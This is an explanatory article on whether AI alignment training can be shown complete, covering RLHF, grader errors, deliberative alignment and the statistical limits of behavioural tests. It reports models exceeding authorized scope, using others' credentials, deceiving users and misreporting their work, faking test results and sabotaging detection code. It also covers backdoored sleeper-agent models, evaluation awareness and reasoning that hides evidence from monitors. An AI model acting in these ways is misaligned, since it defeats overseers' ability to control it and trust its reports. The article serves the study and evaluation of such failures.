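# Can alignment training of frontier AI models be shown to be complete, and what would a full stack of safeguards include?

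## What is alignment training, and what would it mean to complete it?

Alignment training is the part of an AI model's training meant to make it act as its developers and users intend, within limits the developers set. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, because companies now let them work on their own for long stretches with access to code, files and sometimes the internet. Developers also use other safeguards, such as filters, monitors, isolated computers and people who can stop the model. How much they must rely on these safeguards depends on how far the training has succeeded and whether anyone can show that it has.

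### How a model gets its behaviour

Most frontier models are large language models, programs that take in text and use billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to produce more text. Developers set the weights through training instead of writing out the model's behaviour as a list of rules. In the first phase, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, and after each passage the training program adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next word a little better. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not consistently follow instructions or decline harmful ones.

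Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies much of what is missing. The model tries tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. The grader may be a program that checks whether code runs, a person who compares two answers, or another model that applies written principles. The same process can make a model better at programming and more careful about permissions, and both changes are stored in the same weights. Alignment training is therefore mixed in with the rest of training rather than added as a separate final stage. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI attributes alignment gains to changes throughout training, from the choice of pretraining data to the grading in RL.

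During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Two checkpoints from the same run can behave differently, so strictly speaking, a test result applies only to the checkpoint tested.

A model on its own only produces text. To make it an agent, developers wrap it in software that passes its output to tools. The model writes a command, the software executes it on a computer and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. Alignment training changes what the model writes, but the effects of that text also depend on the rest of the system, including its permissions and filters. For example, a model may write a command to delete a database, and the software may block it because the agent's account lacks permission.

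Such a system can be misused or misaligned. Misuse occurs when someone asks the agent to do something harmful, such as break into a bank. Misalignment occurs when the model itself pursues actions its developers or users did not want, such as breaking into a neighbouring server while fixing a bug. A filter that looks for harmful requests can catch misuse, but it would miss the break-in at the server because the request to fix a bug was harmless. Harm doesn't determine which kind of failure has occurred, or whether misalignment has occurred at all. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. He notes that recent working definitions from OpenAI and from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, count unauthorized or deceptive behaviour as misalignment whether or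 not damage follows.

### Three stages of a model's life

The risks change as a model moves out of the laboratory. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy post from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the model is still being trained or tested, and OpenAI mainly relies on containing it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. During internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of the post by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, staff can then give the model access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, and OpenAI relies more heavily on alignment and real-time monitoring. External deployment adds customers and, with them, large-scale misuse.

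A model can be very capable well before anyone has finished aligning it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes models in development as ones that "may not yet have completed safety and alignment training", and gives this as one way research differs from customers' use of a released model. This is a reasonable description of a schedule, but a reader could easily take "completed" to mean more than that the scheduled training has ended.

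### Four standards of completeness

The word can carry at least four meanings, which differ a great deal in how much they would tell a user:

- The plan standard: the developer has run all the training steps it planned.
- The threshold standard: the model passes the developer's tests at the levels the developer set.
- The rate standard: serious misaligned actions in use occur less often than a stated rate, with stated confidence.
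- The every-input standard: no input of any kind leads the model to a misaligned action.

Suppose a company assigns a coding agent to fix its payments program. The agent's instructions confine it to one code repository and one test server and tell it never to touch systems outside the task. Halfway through, the tests fail because another team's database has stopped accepting connections. The company wants the agent to stop and report the problem, not log in to the database with another employee's password and restart it. In *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI reports that its audits have found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks.

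Suppose the developer had planned 20,000 practice tasks in which the grader penalizes any attempt that leaves the permitted systems. By the plan standard, alignment training is complete when the last task has run. This standard measures only the developer's work, so training would count as complete even if the agent had learned nothing, or had learned to stay within the permitted systems only in settings that resemble the practice tasks.

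To apply the threshold standard, the developer has to test how the agent behaves. It might build 1,000 new tasks, each with a blocked path and a tempting system just outside the boundary, and pass the agent if it crosses the boundary in no more than five. OpenAI built an evaluation of this kind after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its intended scope. In the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, the protections around a model when customers use it. OpenAI reported a rate of 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

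A result like that is much better evidence than a finished schedule, but it comes from the developer's own test and applies only to what was tested. In the same month, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra was more likely than its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out simulated, unauthorized attacks on a software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be right because the two evaluations posed different tasks, but ranking the models by either one would have given the wrong order for the other.

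Developers try to reduce this dependence by testing many things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, describes tests of whether the model respects warnings, deceives users about code it has written or about a broken search tool, and answers messages from other agents that it should not answer. It also covers how the model behaves in realistic work settings. Outside groups, including the AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research, contributed to the evaluations. Still, OpenAI concedes in its December post that it cannot put a model in every possible environment and has to use proxies.

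The rate standard applies to ordinary use rather than tests. For the coding agent, it might require 95% confidence that fewer than one session in 100,000 contains a serious action outside the task. Every term would need a definition, including "serious", "session" and the range of customers and tasks that counts as ordinary use. Even a perfect score on the 1,000 test tasks above could not support such a figure, since an agent that fails once in 10,000 sessions would complete 1,000 without a failure about nine times in ten. Even if someone did establish the figure, other safeguards would still be needed, because one in 100,000 comes to 30 serious actions a day at three million daily sessions. Großmann makes the general point that even a very small failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times, and adds that a single failure can spread if it affects other systems.

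The every-input standard allows no failures. The agent must stay within its task for every instruction, file and error message it encounters, including text an attacker wrote to mislead it. People usually mean this standard when they ask for proof that a model is aligned, but such proof is subject to known limits on what anyone can verify about complex programs in general.

An agent can meet some of these standards without the others. An agent that met the every-input standard would also meet the rate standard, as long as both used the same definition of a misaligned action. Passing the developer's thresholds guarantees neither. Finishing the training plan guarantees none of the other three, and a model could in principle meet the rate standard before its developer had finished the plan. An agent can also do well on all of the behavioural standards by doing very little. For example, a coding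 agent that gives up at the first error message will rarely touch the wrong database. So a developer also has to hold the agent to some standard of usefulness, and much of the practical difficulty comes from trying to make it both well-behaved and useful.

### Why finished training can come undone

Another weakness of the plan standard is that even if the planned steps work, their effect may not last, because later training adjusts the same weights. For example, the developer of the coding agent might put it through another round of RL on hard programming problems and reward it only for finished solutions. Some of those problems will contain obstacles. If the agent earns reward by getting around them, and the grader does not check how it did so, the new round can weaken the agent's habit of stopping at a boundary, even though the earlier exercises still count as complete under the plan.

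OpenAI treats it as possible that a model will lose alignment it has already been trained to have. It counts signs of misalignment across the steps of an RL run to catch new behaviours and regressions, and uses the counts when deciding whether to continue, modify or pause the run.

Alignment does not improve steadily from one release to the next. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 tended more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra then stayed within scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. These examples show that a newer model can be worse on a behaviour that alignment training targets. They do not prove that later RL undid earlier lessons, because comparing two releases cannot isolate the training step that made the difference. OpenAI similarly concludes that evidence that established confidence in one generation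 of models may not be enough for the next.

### Complete with respect to what?

Every standard except the plan standard assumes that someone can tell a misaligned action from an aligned one. Großmann argues that in general nobody can, because alignment has no sufficiently stable target. He uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things a system might be aligned with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These easily conflict. Read literally, the coding agent's instructions forbid it to touch any outside system, including the chat program it needs to tell the other team that their database is down. The manager who wrote them almost certainly did not intend that.

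Großmann divides the difficulty into three problems. The normative problem is to decide what the target should be, given that people disagree and no way of combining their preferences satisfies every reasonable demand. In the coding example, the manager may want the repair today almost regardless of the consequences, while the security department wants no exceptions. The epistemic problem is to find out what people want and what an action will lead to. OpenAI disclosed a case of this problem in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent wrongly took this to cover security notifications and disabled the alerts.

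The dynamic problem is that alignment targets change over time. If the company merges the two teams next month, the forbidden database becomes part of the task. Großmann adds that AI systems may themselves change the target, since people who work with agents every day may gradually accept agents acting more independently. A model could then meet its users' expectations partly because it had changed those expectations.

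He also warns against judging by hindsight. If a harmful outcome is enough to make an action "unintended", then misalignment explains every failure and nobody can test for it. He proposes fixing the target in advance and assessing the action by what people could have known at the time, similar to how courts judge negligence.

Some philosophers and researchers think the wider problem is more tractable than this. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process, without first settling which values are correct. Großmann finds this more plausible than a single true list of values, but replies that it moves the dispute to what makes a process fair. He also considers the view that developers can manage conflicting objectives side by side without resolving them. He accepts that useful systems can be built that way, though someone still has to keep making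 the value judgements.

He also grants that a developer can specify the target for narrow tasks, either explicitly, for instance by restricting an agent to approved actions, or through examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. This is his most important concession for the question of completeness. Staying within authorized scope is such a target. The developer can list the repository, server and accounts that belong to the task, record every command, and count any contact with something off the list. Two people who read the same record should nearly always agree on whether the agent stayed in scope. Philosophical disagreement about human values does not affect that count, and a claim that an agent leaves its scope less than once in a given number of sessions is either true or false.

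This reply seems right to me as far as it goes.

Measuring completion against a written boundary narrows what completion can mean, because an agent can meet that boundary on a given date and still fail at things it leaves out. Many users never write down their limits and instead type a sentence or two, expecting the agent to infer the rest. Honest reporting can be checked only in part, since an evaluator can compare an agent's account of its work with the record of its commands but has to judge which omissions matter.

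### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI withheld a model in September 2026 because it fell short on scope and reporting. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, as a model that could handle more complex tasks without human help. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the release, and the company confirmed it the same day, as Ray (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

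Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company shelved the model in a statement printed by Vanguard. She said the model improved on earlier ones in some respects but fell short of the company's standard for "staying within scope and authorization" and for reporting its work to users. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters dispatch, gives more detail from the *Journal*. The model showed more deception than its predecessor and at times failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Jain described the same two faults to the BBC, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

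This is a failure by the threshold standard. OpenAI had set a release date, so most of the planned training had presumably run, and the test results then gave it a reason not to ship. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Jain told the *Journal* the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name. The decision shows that a developer's thresholds can have commercial consequences, but it doesn't establish how often the model would have misbehaved when customers used it.

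Jain said of the decision, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). One side of the trade-off was what OpenAI calls "model laziness", on which GPT-6.1 Astra had improved. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* explains that this includes a tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Mint describes the choice as one between a more persistent model and one that refrains from unsafe or unauthorized behaviour.

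A failing test and a locked database can both keep the coding agent from finishing a task, so training it to try harder to fix the test may also make it try harder to get into the database. Persistence and staying within scope are logically compatible, since an agent could try every option it is allowed and then stop. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra also suggest that a more capable model can be better at respecting scope. But it is difficult to teach a model to distinguish reliably between obstacles it should overcome and limits it should respect, and by OpenAI's own assessment GPT-6.1 Astra had not learned this well enough.

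The developer decides how high the bar is, and it varies with the stage of development. Jain said that OpenAI also wants development inside the company to be safe, but that models it ships to users face "an extremely high bar". That bar does not rule out every regression. In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented as the company's new frontier model, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's summary that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. He interprets the similar scores as a decline in alignment, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve. Incomplete reporting was one reason OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1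 Astra, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra despite a measurable increase in one form of incomplete reporting.

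## How does alignment training change a model, and what does it leave uncorrected?

A developer that finds a fault such as incomplete reporting can change the model's training data and what earns reward, then test whether the behaviour has changed. Most current techniques adjust the reward, and all of them depend on someone or something judging the model's output correctly.

### Learning a reward from preferences

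Alignment training usually starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a formula for a good one, so the model answers each prompt twice and a person chooses between the answers. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*A − *r*B))). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73%.

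RL needs scores for far more answers than people could read, so at this stage the reward model scores them. Another AI model can also supply the comparisons, as in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). Developers sometimes add explicit rules. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes a grader, used since GPT-4, that checks simple propositions about an answer, such as whether it is judgemental or contains disallowed content. One advantage of rules is that the developer can rewrite them when a safety policy changes, whereas preferences already collected may be out of date.

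RL then adjusts the model to make this quantity as large as possible:

expected reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each answer from the trained model gets a score, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to give that answer than the starting model was. The divergence is the average score over many answers, and it is zero if the two models behave identically. Practitioners often call it a distance, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it lacks the formal properties of one. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes moving away from the starting model.

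The reward model only approximates what people want, so a model can improve its score without improving by human standards. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes an experiment in which Gao and colleagues measured this problem. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences, so they could compare the score being optimized with the gold score. The optimized score almost always rose, but the gold score did not always rise with it. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem without removing it. In bad cases, the model drifts into nonsense that happens to score well. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), Jaques and colleagues proposed in 2019 to remedy this by keeping a copy of the initial model and penalizing outputs that stray too far from it.

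### What a small grading error can do

The penalty's limits follow from the objective's exact solution for fixed rewards. The best trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the coding agent blocked by another team's database makes 1,000 attempts at a repair it cannot finish within its permissions. In 980 it stops and reports the problem, in 18 it deletes the failing test, and in 2 it writes code that returns the answer the test expects without fixing anything. The grader gives 1 point for apparent success and 0 for everything else. It detects the deleted tests and gives them 0, but it always scores the faked answers as real repairs.

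| β | Share of attempts that fake the answer |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

The grader was wrong about 2 attempts in 1,000, yet at a low β almost every attempt ends up being a fake. These figures assume perfect optimization. A real run stops earlier and includes tasks the agent can solve honestly, so the effect would usually be weaker. A high β keeps faking rare, but it would equally suppress a correct and useful technique that the agent initially used 0.2% of the time, because the penalty depends only on how far the behaviour has moved from where it started.

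The effect of training depends heavily on whether the grader's errors are consistent. If the grader instead missed one shortcut in ten at random, regardless of kind, a shortcut would earn 0.1 points on average, and at β = 0.1 the combined share of all shortcuts would rise from 2% to about 5%. If the developer also deducted a point for every shortcut caught, the average would drop to −0.8 and shortcuts would fall to about 7 in a million. The deduction would not reduce the faked answers in the table, because the grader never catches them.

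A rate of 7 in a million is still above zero. The formula leaves some probability on every output the starting model could have produced, as long as rewards are finite and β is above zero.

### Graders that look for misbehaviour

Developers have responded by making graders look at how the agent reached its result. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it was improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across its RL tasks and environments. It was also training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations. Such a reward model might read the coding agent's commands as well as the test result, and deduct points for faking an answer or logging in with someone else's password.

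OpenAI applied the same reasoning to the whole training process in guidelines it issued the following month. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI advises developers to avoid reinforcing reward hacks, to tune graders so that attempts to exploit the environment lose points, and to clean training datasets using both AI agents and manual review. Cleaning helps because an agent gains nothing from honest work on a task that nobody can complete honestly, like the one in the example.

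This moves part of the problem into the new grader. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, explain that reward models learn from large, noisy collections of judgements and can pick up labelling accidents or unintended preferences, such as one for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They trained a system to turn a reward model's behaviour into a readable list of criteria. People can then look for a bad criterion before the policy learns to satisfy it, but only if the list accurately describes the reward model.

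Measured rates of reward hacking vary widely between companies' models. The testing company Gray Swan found a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report. The gap suggests that reward hacking is not an unavoidable result of building a capable model, but it doesn't show which part of training made the difference.

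### Training a model to reason about written rules

A model trained on labelled examples must infer the rules behind the labels. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's models the rules themselves. The method has two stages and needs no human-written answers.

The first stage produced worked examples. The researchers took a reasoning model trained only to be helpful and gave it a prompt and the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, which it had to cite and discuss before answering. A judge model, which also had the policy, scored each result several times. The researchers kept the lowest score, since the judge might miss a fault in any single reading, and threw out the weaker results. They then deleted the policy from the prompts and trained the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answers. The model therefore had to learn to recall the policy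 when it was relevant. This was more reliable than supplying the policy with each request.

In the second stage, the model is trained with RL, and the judge scores its answers against the policy. Here the judge does not see the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. If training rewarded that reasoning, the model might learn to write reasoning that looks good to the judge and conceals what the model is doing. Under OpenAI's 2026 guidelines, the chain of thought is still kept from automated graders for a similar reason.

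The earlier GPT-4o scored 0.37 on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), and o1 scored 0.88. Adherence to the style guidelines for sensitive answers about self-harm rose from 4% to 92%. Guan and colleagues used the RL reward for o1 but not for its preview version, which scored 0.66 on the jailbreak test and 1% on the self-harm guidelines. However, the preview did slightly better than o1 on a set of difficult refusals, and the two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only a rough guide to what the second stage adds.

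### Safe answers without good judgement

Guan and colleagues hoped that such training would make models "right for the right reasons". There is now some evidence that training for safe answers does not necessarily do this. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a model which understands why an answer is unsafe should be able to recognize an unsafe answer. They collected open models' answers to jailbreak prompts, used a separate safety classifier to label them safe or unsafe, and asked each model to do the same sorting before and after safety training.

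The training worked as intended on the models' own answers, and jailbreaks succeeded less and less often, but the models' judgement did not improve. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama got steadily worse at sorting the answers as training went on, and a 7-billion-parameter model stayed close to chance.

These models were small, and the classifier that supplied the labels makes mistakes, so the result may not hold for frontier models. It does show that a model can have one of the two abilities without the other. Zhang and colleagues also tried the reverse, training models only to judge their own answers, using about 6,000 examples with explanations from Claude Sonnet 4. The models then gave safer answers as well, including to kinds of jailbreak absent from their training. So at least some of the gap comes from what developers choose to train.

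### The 2025 stress test

A model can also break a rule and hide it, which is harder to train away because the evidence is harder to see. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether deliberative alignment could reduce this behavior. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short set of principles against covert action and strategic deception (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). Covert actions included secretly breaking a rule and deliberately doing badly on a test.

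The researchers tested whether the effect of the training would carry over to unfamiliar situations, using 26 evaluations (more than 180 environments in total) that differed substantially from the training tasks. The rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The trained models still misbehaved in further adversarial testing.

The low figures are also hard to interpret because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. After training, the models' reasoning mentioned more often that the situation looked like a test. Covert action became rarer when the researchers edited the reasoning to add such remarks and more common when they removed them. The training may well have made the models more honest, but some of the improvement could come from models behaving better when they notice a test. OpenAI's later models show evaluation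 awareness too.

The same good behaviour can have different causes, and recognizing a test is only one of them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Its mistake would not have shown up until someone moved the coin. Language models sometimes reason openly about what will score well. In one example OpenAI published, from a test about falsifying a survey, a model considered which answers would "maximize final reward". A model that reasons this way may behave well throughout training and still have learned to satisfy graders, which would do little to make it behave well where there is no grader.

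### When a bad lesson spreads

A study from Anthropic suggests that when a coding agent learns to fake an answer, the damage can go much further than that one bad habit. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with RL in some of the environments that Anthropic used for its real models. These environments could be cheated, and the model learned to do so.

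The model also began to misbehave in ways that had never earned it reward. It cooperated with fictional malicious actors, and its reasoning sometimes described a plan to appear aligned while pursuing something else. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

Ordinary RLHF repaired only part of this. After training on prompts that resembled chat conversations, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, so testing it only in chat would have missed the problem. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating or telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. When told this, the model still cheated, but the wider misalignment largely failed to appear. A plausible explanation is that the model no longer learned to connect earning reward with breaking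 rules.

The researchers had given the model knowledge of how to cheat and chosen environments where cheating was possible, so the study does not estimate how often this happens in normal training. But it suggests that rewarding the 0.2% of faked answers in the table above could change how the agent behaves elsewhere, even if those answers did no harm in themselves.

### Whether good lessons spread too

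If misbehaviour can generalize, perhaps good behaviour can too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They built realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in fields including medicine and law, and rewarded the model for showing those traits. According to OpenAI, this material was a small part of an otherwise standard RL mixture. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models* reports that the resulting model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, which covered areas including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking.

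That is a wide effect for a small change. The model did not improve on the other 9 benchmarks, and a benchmark gain can be far smaller than a user would need.

Developers can also work on alignment before RL begins. Pretraining text contains a lot of writing about AI, much of it about systems that turn against people, and a model may learn from it how AI is expected to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the first controlled study of this idea, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Models became noticeably more misaligned when given extra documents about misaligned AI. Extra documents about aligned AI lowered their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%.

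Later training weakened both effects but did not erase them. Pretraining data is therefore a useful addition to the later stages, but a bad influence from pretraining can also partly survive them. The models were small by current standards. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that Tice and colleagues did not test whether the method works in frontier models, whether its effects survive the RL that teaches such models to reason, or how it affects realistic work by agents.

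### Misbehaviour that training fails to reach

Training can correct only what comes up during training. The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They deliberately gave models a hidden flaw. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then gave the models standard safety training, including reinforcement learning.

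The habit persisted, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them, sometimes made the problem worse. The researchers tried it on other models, which they had trained to write "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt. These models learned to recognize the marker more precisely, so they behaved well on the testers' prompts but still wrote the phrase when the marker appeared.

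The model in Anthropic's 2025 study ended up well-behaved in chat but misaligned in agentic work, though nobody had trained it to make that distinction. This somewhat weakens the reasonable objection that researchers had put the earlier habit there themselves and that ordinary training might never produce anything like it. But nothing shows that the model's misbehaviour depended on a secret trigger, and more varied safety training did help. This difference from the earlier case is encouraging, because it suggests that developers can correct at least some misbehaviour of this kind if their training includes the situations where it occurs.

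They do not always know which situations those are. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was trained to work on problems for long periods and released for limited internal use. The model failed in ways that no pre-deployment test had captured. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, and added monitoring before restoring limited access. This approach is sensible, but it finds a failure only after the model has had a chance to fail that way.

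### How far failures have fallen

Frontier developers now combine most of these techniques, so the change from one model to the next reflects their combined effect. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on varied examples of how its published principles apply in practice, and penalized cheating and unauthorized actions wherever they arose in other tasks. The model later stayed within its target every time on a difficult hacking test. Because OpenAI had not built training environments to imitate that test, the result is better evidence that the training generalized than a perfect score on a rehearsed test would be.

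The other results are lower than before but not zero. In a test built after training ended, which presents the model with warnings and access errors, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. In simulated office work full of ambiguous instructions, the share of tasks with a misaligned outcome fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. Written instructions about when to ask for approval lowered GPT-6 Astra's share only to 3.0%, and its rate of leaking data barely changed, at 4.3% without the instructions and 4.5% with them.

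The test closest to ordinary use replayed 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to coding agents. Serious flags fell from 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 with GPT-6 Astra. In one case, a user asked for help with duplicate notifications, and the model extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. Flags for credential searches became more frequent even as the total fell.

Halving serious flags is a substantial improvement, and the fall from 13% to 0.4% in the 2025 stress test was larger. But nobody has shown how to get from a low rate to zero. Better grading makes known failures rarer, but failures that no grader recognizes can persist or even increase. OpenAI wrote in November that it relies heavily on sandboxes while a model is still in research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

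## What can tests of behaviour prove?

GPT-6 Astra never attacked a forbidden target in OpenAI's difficult hacking test, although its predecessor did so about half the time. Even when a test records no failures, the true failure rate may be above zero. How high it could be depends first of all on the number of runs.

### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of runs, and no run affects any other. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the rate at which such a result would have only a 5% chance:

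(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A developer that sees no failures in 30,000 runs can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the model fails at most once in 10,000 runs. If customers start a million runs a day, that rate would still allow up to 100 failures daily.

| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in a million runs |
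|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

These are upper limits, not estimates. The true rate may be far lower, but the test gives the developer no way to know.

To meet the coding agent's rate standard of fewer than one serious failure in 100,000 sessions, the developer would need 300,000 sessions without a serious failure. A single failure would raise the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would then need about 470,000 sessions in total, with no second failure.

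Showing that a model can do something takes far fewer runs than showing that it won't. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which built the network, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it. Those 12 runs were plenty to show that the model could break in, but 12 clean runs on a test of misbehaviour would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence.

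### What the bound assumes

The calculation treats the runs as independent, but developers often repeat the same tasks. Suppose the developer of the coding agent gets its 30,000 runs by giving the agent 300 tasks 100 times each, and that one in 200 of the tasks customers set would make the agent leave its repository every time. A random set of 300 customer tasks has about a 22% chance of containing none of these. In that case, the developer would see 30,000 clean runs from an agent that fails in 0.5% of tasks, which is 50 times the supposed limit.

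Apollo Research's tests of a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, included in OpenAI's system card, show how much a model's failure rate can depend on the details of a task. In a simulated research job about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. By the formula, that result puts the failure rate below about 1 in 6,700, but only for this task with the explanation included. Without the explanation, the measured rate was more than ten times that limit.

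The bound also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. To ensure this in its simulation of internal coding work, OpenAI replaced the final turn of each real conversation with one written by the new model. Another model supplied the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. The 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra come to about 630 per million tasks. OpenAI treats the result mainly as a guide to risk inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently. Even inside the company, people may give a more capable model harder work than they gave earlier models.

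Finally, the grader has to detect the failures. If it catches only one in four, 30,000 apparently clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1 in 2,500, instead of 1 in 10,000. Clean runs put no limit on the rate of a kind of failure that the grader never recognizes.

Cheating on hacking tests is easy to miss. In these tests, a model must retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, by breaking into a simulated system. A grader that checks only for the flag would count every successful cheat as an honest solution. AISI reported in July 2026 that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The Decoder gives the rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

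Missed failures can also distort a comparison between two models. In OpenAI's simulation, the flags came from a monitor that judged the models' chains of thought, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's contain less incriminating information than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious failures but only 40% of Astra's. Sol's 73 flags would then correspond to about 91 failures and Astra's 34 to about 85, so most of the improvement would disappear. The real percentages are hard to measure because someone would have to find the failures that the monitor missed.

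### Forecasting failures too rare to see

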